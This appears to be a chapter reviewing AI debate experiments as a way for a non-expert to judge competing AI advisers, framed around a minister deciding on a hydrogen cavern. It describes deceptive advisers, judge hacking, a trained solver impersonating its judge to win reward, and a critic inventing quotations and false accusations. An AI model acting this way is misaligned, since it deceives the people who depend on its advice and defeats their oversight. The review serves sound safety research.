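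Collina and colleagues found instead that competition makes advisers more helpful. The results differ because their advisers commit in advance to a way of answering that the user knows, while the political advisers can say whatever suits them at the time. Collina and colleagues think commitment fairly describes current AI models, which companies train at great expense and then leave unchanged, but that it may fit less well as AI agents begin to remember and adapt. Without commitment, adding a second adviser could make the first one less honest.

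The political model also shows why experience with slanted experts may not carry over to liars. The expert's goal is fairly close to the leader's, and he tells the truth when lying would push the decision too far past that goal. A deceptive adviser that wants the cavern to fail doesn't have this reason to tell the truth.

AI advisers may also gain far more trust than human experts ever had. A minister who doubts a general can read a newspaper, ask her staff or call a rival expert. If one AI system summarises the news, drafts the staff's memos and decides which objections reach her, these sources may all repeat the same lie. The system may win her trust without being extraordinarily persuasive, by giving excellent advice for years. A minister who questions all of that advice will fall behind colleagues who do not. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, four correct answers made students much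 more willing to follow an AI adviser's wrong advice.

A rival AI system could expose the lie if the two systems are not cooperating and the minister is willing to listen. So the comparison with human experts is reassuring only if she has an independent source to consult and a safe choice to fall back on. She has both, since she can telephone a geologist and refuse the plan. If refusing meant blackouts all winter, she would be closer to the chess player in a lost position, who has good reason to follow even a suspect adviser.

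## Whether human judges beat chance after hearing both sides

The official may be able to decide sensibly without knowing who is lying, but she would decide better if she learned something about the cavern from hearing both advisers. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have tested whether people learn from such exchanges. They give a judge a question with two possible answers and an argument for each. In these tests, some judges have beaten chance without learning anything from the advisers, while others have learned from them but not clearly done better than chance.

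### Short debates about a story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quoted passages. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story before choosing an answer. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the story and the quoted passages, and some with the arguments as well. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages, so the arguments added nothing. Judges who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

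In the earlier experiment, the writers had argued independently, so neither had rebutted the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments for both answers, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the arguments showed no benefit even when judges had stronger incentives to abstain if unsure.

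Excluding abstentions, judges who heard both sides were right 78% of the time, far above the 50% expected by chance. But judges who saw no arguments were right 81% of the time. They could read parts of the story themselves, and the quoted passages showed them where to look, so the arguments could add little.

### Judges who could not see the text

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not read the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, served as debaters and judges. Before each debate, the judge gave a probability for each answer, and in 91% of debates these probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The judge could ask for more rounds, which slightly lowered their score, and learned the correct answer afterwards. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Since they began almost undecided, nearly all of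 their success must have come from what the debaters wrote and quoted.

In the same experiment, debate showed no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right after 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated quotations it had already used.

Khan and colleagues got better results with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 78% after consultancies and 60% with no adviser. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, so the figures are for practised judges. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those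 answers were right.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the papers' titles suggest. After hearing both sides, judges were right 78% of the time in the two-turn experiment and 84% and 88% in the later ones. The accuracy they could reach without the debaters changed the most, falling from 81% to somewhere between 50% and 60%.

Verified quotations probably explain much of the judges' success. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had not read the real story could not tell. Their experiment therefore shows that people can use reliable evidence when two opponents select it for them, which is how debate narrows an information gap. If the official's advisers can quote the sonar survey, and somebody guarantees the quotations, these results are a good reason for her to listen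 to both. She can learn much less from them about a dispute over the flow equation, because quoting the equation would not help her understand it.

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates in which the judge chose wrongly, each of which could have more than one fault. In 46% of them the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, which is easy to avoid. Better debaters would make fewer mistakes when arguing honestly, but they would also argue better when being dishonest.

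It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the debaters attacking each other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with two separate consultancies, using an AI model as the judge. In the consultancies, the judge heard a case for each answer, but neither consultant replied to the other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
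|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, almost all the improvement came from hearing a case for both answers. On hard ones, the exchange of replies added another 3.7 percentage points. If people respond in the same way, much of the value of a second adviser comes from showing the official that there is a case for the other answer, and having the advisers rebut each other adds less than one would expect from the 2018 proposal.

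### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, has no hidden text. One AI model solves a programming problem or a coloured-grid puzzle and argues for its solution. Another model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. Nobody tells either debater to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so the experiment tests whether a critic helps a judge catch mistakes rather than deception.

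The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored the judge by averaging how well it recognised correct solutions and how well it recognised incorrect ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

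From only five pairs, the researchers hypothesise that a judge gains from a critic only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. These two conditions separated the pairs that gained from those that did not. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own after the critic objected, summarising the objection as if it were testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

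If it is right, that is bad news for the official. Both of her advisers surely know more about salt than she does, so the first condition holds. But a critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that input. When an adviser tells the official that the equation fails under rapid changes of pressure, she has nothing similar to work through and can only note what each adviser said, as the unsuccessful judges did.

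### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. They screened 650 people and recruited 34 who accepted the mainstream scientific view of it and 34 who were sceptical of that view. These judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an initial answer, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI advisers had scientific sources to cite.

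| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The overall figures for each procedure come from 448 sessions, so 70.1% is well above the 50% expected by chance, even allowing for each judge taking part in several sessions. But the judges were already well above chance before they heard anything, and debate added about 7 points.

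Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges benefited most from debate, with accuracy 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. But the two groups of judges gained almost exactly the same amount from before the debate to after it. The 15-point difference is so large because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a mainstream judge began with the true answer and a consultant argued for a false one, the judge gave up the true answer 60% of the time.

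Debate was less likely to correct judges who were confident in their wrong answers. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, a third of those at least 70% confident in it changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with about 60% of those at most 40% confident.

Judges were also overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant 50% after debate, and clearly less useful after consultancy.

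Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the experiment does not show whether debate helps people who disagree about the climate.

### A test with 507 people

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, which appeared in October 2026, gave the debaters no sources to quote, and its participants had to judge claims they could not check, as the official does. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Both copies wrote each round simultaneously, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

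Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built aircraft that could fly faster than sound, or that they have not managed to do so reliably. This choice divided them into those who began with a true belief about the topic and those who began with a false one. If one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its members at random. Participants then chose between two narrower statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. They read a debate about these statements and chose again.

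Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy in a separate group that heard only one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. Its accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it, and the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

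The table includes the answers that two more groups gave after reading debates but before discussing them. The last column gives a 95% interval for the final accuracy, which is roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result. The interval is calculated from the number of right answers, treating all the answers as independent.

| Group | People | Before | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
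| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 38–60% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 47–67% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 48–68% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 54–71% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 45–63% |

On its own, the debate group does not show that people beat chance after hearing both sides, because its interval includes 50%. Of its 92 members, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. The gain after the debate was significant, but the participants had started below 50%, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic.

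The changes in people's answers suggest that they learned something from hearing both sides. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) changed to the right one. Of the 38 who began with the right answer, 4 (11%) changed to the wrong one. If people had been guessing again, they would have switched about equally often whichever answer they started with. After consultancy, in which people heard a single adviser, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so they became no more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

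Adding the 127 and 105 people in the other groups, who answered before a discussion, to the 92 in the debate group gives 190 right answers out of 324, or 58.6%. The interval around this figure, 53% to 64%, excludes 50%, but it is probably a little too narrow because some participants read the same debates and could have made the same mistakes. Even so, people in this experiment probably beat chance by a modest margin.

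Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on what participants believed at the start. In the debate group, people who began with a true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those who began with a false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. Debate helped the people with false beliefs more, but they still did worse than the 50% expected by chance. The official has no opinion about salt, so she fits neither group. If she began at 50% and changed her mind at the same rates as the debate group, she would end up at about 62%.

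The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is also weaker here than it looks. The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough for chance to explain the difference. The debate group improved much more, but it also started 10 points lower. The results from the related-question group don't establish that what judges learn from a debate carries over to other questions, although Carro and colleagues suggest that it does. The related-question group ended up about as accurate as the debate group, but the true difference between them could be 13 points or more in either direction.

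Judges in this experiment did far worse than the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. The lack of verified quotations is a plausible reason, but Khan and colleagues also trained and selected their judges, whereas each participant here read one short debate on an unfamiliar subject. Measuring how much the quotations matter would require an experiment that varied only the quotations.

AI judges responded differently from people. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite significant. So results from AI judges, including those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may not reliably predict how the official would do.

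### Several judges instead of one

The official could ask two colleagues to read the reports and then take a vote. Carro and colleagues estimated how well this might work by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The interval around 65.3% runs from 54% to 75%, so groups with weighted votes did beat chance after the debate.

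Voting helps because individual mistakes can cancel out. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 63% of the time, a majority of seven 68%, and a majority of 101 about 96%. But under the same assumption, voting makes the result worse when judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 44.4% of the time, like the participants who began with a false belief, a majority of three will be right 42% of the time and a majority of 101 only 13%. In the experiment, when most members of a group had begun with a false general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time even after the debate.

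Independence is the harder condition to meet. The official's colleagues would read the same two reports and might all fall for the same argument, so adding two more lawyers from her department would help less than calculated.

Discussion did not make participants more accurate. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each participant had a discussion with two AI systems, which also made no significant difference to accuracy.

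Carro and colleagues studied how opinions spread by running discussions between AI judges instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge outnumbered by believers in the false view gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge outnumbered by believers in the true view adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. Requiring a panel of three to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

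This suggests that wrong positions spread more easily when all the judges are alike. But the judges with false beliefs were following an instruction, and may have stuck to it more firmly than a person sticks to a mistaken opinion. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which combined different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. With seven judges, those in the minority adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time and abandoned it 11.1% of the time. The experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds caused the reversal.

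A jury may also protect against what researchers call judge hacking, in which an adviser learns where a judge goes wrong and exploits it. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The danger is clearest in a debate like the one about the gas log, which ends on a single claim that the advisers helped to choose. A judge who is right about 90% of claims could still be wrong every time if the liar can steer the debate to one of the other 10%.

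Suppose the debate could end on any of 1,000 claims, and each judge would misjudge 100 of them. If three judges would all misjudge the same 100, a majority vote would too. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges would misjudge about 28 claims, and a vote of seven about 3. The liar then has far fewer claims to exploit, but it needs only one. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed statements to defend, so their results do not show how well a jury would do against a liar that can search for such a claim.

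## How far persuasiveness depends on being correct

Human judges were right 88% of the time in one of these experiments and 58% in another. A simple model helps to explain how results can differ so much:

odds that the judge picks the truthful adviser = advantage of arguing for the truth / deceptive adviser's advantage in skill

The model is only an illustration, and nobody knows either number for the official's case. "Skill" covers everything that wins verdicts whichever answer is right, such as clear writing, speed and knowing what the judge likes. An advantage of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that arguing for the truth doubles the truthful adviser's odds of winning, but the deceptive adviser's advantage in skill triples his own. The truthful adviser's odds are then 2 to 3, so the judge is right 40% of the time, less often than if she flipped a coin. If she knew both numbers, she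 could side with the adviser she found less convincing and be right 60% of the time.

The four views make different assumptions about these numbers. People who expect truth to win think that its advantage is large, and that it grows as both advisers improve, because a better truthful adviser finds more flaws. Khan and colleagues found some support for this, since judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive. People who hold this view also want evenly matched advisers, which keeps the advantage in skill close to 1. People who worry about obfuscated arguments think that truth's advantage can shrink to 1 on some questions, so that only skill decides who wins. Those who would rather assess the advisers doubt that a novice can tell from the arguments whether truth or skill has convinced her. A judge who only wants to limit her losses doesn't need truth to have any advantage,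 as long as she has a safe choice.

When two copies of one model debate, neither should be more skilled, so the judge's odds of picking the correct answer give a rough estimate of the advantage of arguing for the truth. The 88% accuracy reported by Khan and colleagues gives odds of about 7 to 1. The 57.6% from the October 2026 experiment, whose debaters had nothing to quote, gives about 1.4 to 1. To win as often as a truthful opponent, a liar would therefore need enough extra skill to multiply its odds of winning by about 7 in a debate with verified quotations, but only by about 1.4 without them.

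### Rhetoric in detective stories

The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a debater can gain an advantage of about 1.4 just by changing how it argues. AI systems debated four short mysteries, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the events, made its accusation and rebutted the other's, without inventing any facts. The 369 participants read one debate each, never saw the story, and earned an extra 50 cents if they sided with the culprit's accuser.

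Each story had one ordinary debate and sixteen in which the researchers had rewritten one side's accusation and rebuttal. They rewrote the culprit's accuser as often as the other side, so that they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. There were four kinds of rewriting:

| Change to one side's speeches | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps returning to one early fact and weighs everything else against it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
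| Uses a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Puts ordinary facts into legal or technical jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Adds length, including a second reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant, but none of the four separate shifts is. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of rewriting, so the experiment can't show which kinds worked or whether some worked better than others. The extra length also changes more than style. A judge who gives some weight to a second relevant reason isn't necessarily making a mistake.

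In the model, the rewriting multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44 (interval 1.14 to 1.83). As a rough illustration, if the same effect held in the other experiments and only the liar used such rhetoric, the judges' accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84% in debates with verified quotations, and from 57.6% to about 49% in debates without them. The two effects might cancel out if the truthful side used the same rhetoric, but Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used it.

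The researchers first tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of jargon and fallacies that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and the average effect of unselected rhetoric is probably smaller. The selected kind may still be more relevant to the official, because a determined liar could also test its drafts on simulated judges and keep the best of a thousand instead of the first that passed.

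The setup may have exaggerated the effect in another way. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon, as an able one presumably would have tried to do. The results show that people are swayed by rhetoric that nobody challenges, which is less damaging to debate than if they were swayed by rhetoric that an opponent had just exposed.

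In the ordinary debates, 71% of judges sided with whoever spoke first. That figure was 67% when the researchers rewrote the first speaker's side and 50% when they rewrote the second speaker's, so the first speaker gained nothing from the rewriting. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the drop from 71% to 67% may well be chance, but the pooled estimate depends on assuming that the rhetoric helps both sides equally.

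### When the truth is a handicap

The judges' low overall accuracy is at least as worrying as the shift. They were right about 52% of the time in this experiment and about 51% of the time in the ordinary debates, so the truthful side had almost no advantage even when neither side used any special rhetoric. This is partly because Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect in each story the one whom readers of the original mystery had been most inclined to think guilty.

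Truth's advantage also varied greatly from story to story. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback, but only 29% were right about a missing briefcase. These figures correspond to advantages of about 2.5 and 0.4. An advantage below 1 is a handicap, so in the briefcase story the side with the wrong answer had the easier job. (The culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that people judged best, so speaking order may explain part of the difference.)

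A story about a stolen necklace shows how this can happen. The thief wore pointed heels, which left marks in the bedroom carpet. An innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence such as the marks, 29 were right. Of the 16 who relied on something else, many decided that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets, and only 4 were right. The official's cavern may have a similar feature, such as an old crack that looks alarming but has no effect on the roof. A deceptive adviser who recommends refusal could simply talk about the crack.

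Spotting the rhetoric did not help people find the culprit. About 30% of those who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the more biased side afterwards. They had sided with it less often than everyone else (48% of the time versus 63%), but their verdicts were no more accurate. By design, the truthful side used the rhetoric as often as the other side, so its presence was no evidence of which side was truthful. Distrusting it took as many votes from truthful accusers as from false ones. Confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, as the people most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time.

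### Many claims, accurate or not

A debater with more to say may win for that reason alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people unusually good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a partner who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

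The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom had been world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly and were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the next experiment.

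The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered almost at once, with 294 words per message, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restrictions cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

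The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims, and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could say afterwards whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, but their answers had almost no connection with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one).

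These experiments measure persuasive skill and give very little evidence about whether the truthful side would win a debate. The policy proposals had no right answer. Each participant heard one persuader, with no opponent to correct a false claim. The AI's lead was also over people, whereas both of the official's advisers are AI systems. If the advisers are equally fluent, their fluency cancels out in the odds model, and the advantage of being truthful could still be large or small.

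The findings about accuracy are more relevant to the official, although they are correlations and don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. They suggest that being correct hardly helps an adviser persuade a listener who hears only one side. An opponent could change that by correcting the false claims, if it has time. If the deceptive adviser makes 37 claims in the time the truthful one needs to refute five, the official will be left with 32 unanswered claims.

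Talking to an AI initially shifted participants' opinions by 12.9 points, but when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but it doesn't help the official, who must decide by Friday.

### Sincere and insincere arguments

In most debate experiments, a debater "lies" by defending an answer that the researchers have marked as wrong, though it may sincerely believe that answer. The official's deceptive adviser knows that its answer is false, which might make its arguments weaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI systems argue better for positions they hold.

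They first asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They repeated and reworded the questions, and dropped every question on which any model's position changed. On the remaining 145, the models debated each other in pairs, and each model argued both positions. A weaker AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, which is another form of the odds model. A 120-point lead doubles a player's odds of winning, and a 191-point lead triples them. The strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, finished 199 points ahead of the weakest, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gives o3 odds of about 3 to 1. A threefold advantage in skill is therefore realistic for two commercial models, at least on questions like these and with an AI judge.

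Every model had a higher rating when it argued for its own opinion than when it argued against it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but models arguing against their own opinions may also have had weaker cases and a judge who already disagreed with them. For example, one dilemma is about whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. All four debaters presumably opposed taking the bribe, as would the model judging the debate. A debater defending the bribe is then insincere, but it also has the weaker case and must change the judging model's mind. Consistent with this explanation, when the judging model heard the same dilemma debated 24 times by different models, it chose the same position about 84% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended it. Sincerity may also have contributed, but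 the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the judging model's own opinion.

The researchers also compared single arguments outside the debates. Another model, GPT-5-chat, read a sincere and an insincere argument by the same debater about the same dilemma, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the insincere argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate accounts, which a reader could mistake for quality, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation may be that anyone who defends an unpopular position has to explain more.

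Either way, the insincere arguments looked better but persuaded the judges less often. If this also happens with human judges and factual questions, a well-organised report full of evidence would not be a sign that the adviser is sincere, and might even be slight evidence that it isn't.

When the models could choose which side to defend, they often abandoned their own opinion for the one the judge was likely to hold. Carro and colleagues described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it, such as a vengeful person for a model that opposed revenge. Without this description, the models rarely switched sides. An adviser told that the official has spoken in favour of hydrogen might recommend approval for that reason alone, if its developers had rewarded it for persuading her.

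### What training to win does

When developers reward a model for answers that a judge approves of, the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model difficult mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its final answers were correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and received the remaining share. Neither the solver nor the critic saw the correct answers during this training.

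| How the researchers trained the solver | Highest share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with a judge alone and training with the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy then stayed close to its peak instead of falling, as it did with the judge alone. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

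When the solver faced only the judge, it learned to add passages in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic approving the solution. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the solver faced a critic, it did not learn to impersonate anyone, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

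The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers on purpose, but during training it gradually went back to solving the problems properly. They suspect that this was the easier way to win. Being correct evidently gave the solver a considerable advantage, but the judge was well placed to recognise a correct answer because it could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, whereas the official can't solve any of hers.

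The critic caused the most trouble. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers then penalised criticisms that exceeded a limit, set at between 50 and 150 words in different runs, which kept the contest balanced. They think training with debate will normally produce a debater that exploits the judge unless the rules restrain it. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. A rule that stops the official's deceptive adviser from overwhelming her with claims might also stop the truthful one from explaining how salt flows.

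Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and raised objections such as that a problem had not specified which kind of number it meant. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, even though the solver used its replies partly to make accusations in capital letters.

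In a further test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to judge solutions accurately when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from. The official's truthful adviser could likewise know that the roof will crack and have every reason to tell her, but fail to find an argument that she will accept.

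## How checking one side first biases the judgement

The official cannot follow either report in full, but she can check some of the claims. If an adviser cites a figure from a paper on rock salt, she can check whether the figure is in the paper. Suppose 99% of a truthful adviser's claims pass such a check, because even honest advisers make mistakes, and 95% of a deceptive adviser's claims pass, because a good liar keeps nearly everything accurate. She picks five claims at random from one of the two reports, and all five pass.

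Passing all five checks is very weak evidence that the adviser is honest, even though it feels like proof. A truthful adviser passes all five with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and a deceptive one with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.951 / 0.774, or 1.23. If she began at 50%, she should now be 55% confident that this adviser is truthful. Her confidence should rise so little because a deceptive adviser would usually produce a clean result too, as with the 20 sound steps out of 1,000.

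With the payoffs given earlier, the official should approve the full plan only if she is more than 80% confident that the cavern is sound. If she treated a 55% chance as proof and approved the plan, it would lose about £125 million on average.

### How the order decides the verdict

Suppose the judge is in a hurry and checks only five claims, all from one adviser. She accepts that adviser's answer if all five pass, and otherwise accepts the other adviser's answer. She is right 95% of the time if she checks the truthful adviser, because all five of its claims pass that often, but only 23% of the time if she checks the deceptive adviser, because she is then right only when at least one claim fails.

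The table compares this rule with three others. When the judge checks both advisers, she sides with the one that has fewer failures and tosses a coin if they tie.

| What the official checks | Right if the truthful adviser comes first | Right if the deceptive adviser comes first | Right if the order is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims from the first adviser | 95% | 23% | 59% |
| Ten claims from the first adviser | 90% | 40% | 65% |
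| Five claims from each adviser | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Twenty claims from each adviser | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the order is random, checking five claims from each adviser is no better than checking five from one, and it takes twice as long. Both advisers pass every check 74% of the time, and the judge then has to guess at random. Ten checks on a single adviser do better, with 65% accuracy, so checking only one side is not foolish in itself.

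An adviser may be able to get itself checked first. It could deliver its report a day early, write a shorter summary, or link to every source so that its claims are easier to check, all of which would look like good service. If the deceptive adviser manages this, the official does far worse than a coin toss under the hurried rule, but she is still right 59% of the time if she checks both advisers equally.

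### Why five passes feel like proof

A judge can give the first check too much weight by forgetting that the other adviser would probably have passed too, by stopping early, or by interpreting later evidence in light of the first result.

When the first adviser has passed five checks, there is an 85% chance that the second would also pass five, which would put the official back at 50%. There is a 15% chance that the second would fail at least one, in which case she could be 85% confident in the first. A judge who looks only at the first adviser's perfect score overlooks both possibilities. She assumes that a liar would be caught easily, when the liar in this case usually passes.

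Five passes justify 55% confidence whether or not the judge had planned to check more claims. It is a mistake, though, to settle the matter at 55% when the decision requires 80% and she could still check more. A first decision may also affect what people look for next. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* describes an experiment on epidemic response in which 17 participants, working under time pressure, made a flawed decision from biased data. When they could then ask for more datasets, they chose an average of 2.9 that supported their decision and 1.8 that conflicted with it. With so few participants, the experiment only weakly supports the idea that a judge who has made up her mind stops looking for reasons to change it.

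Early evidence can also change how she reads later evidence. Suppose the second adviser writes that the cavern walls will move by about 10 centimetres a year, and the source gives a range of 8 to 12. A judge with no preference would probably accept this, but one who already trusts the first adviser might count it as an error.

A judge who checks one side first tends to read later evidence as favouring the side she already prefers, which psychologists call information distortion. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, points out that this breaks the rule for updating odds, which requires that the likelihood ratio not depend on her existing preference. She counts her first impression twice, once in the odds and again in her reading of the new evidence. Russo adds that people do not notice themselves doing this, and that nobody has found a way to eliminate it.

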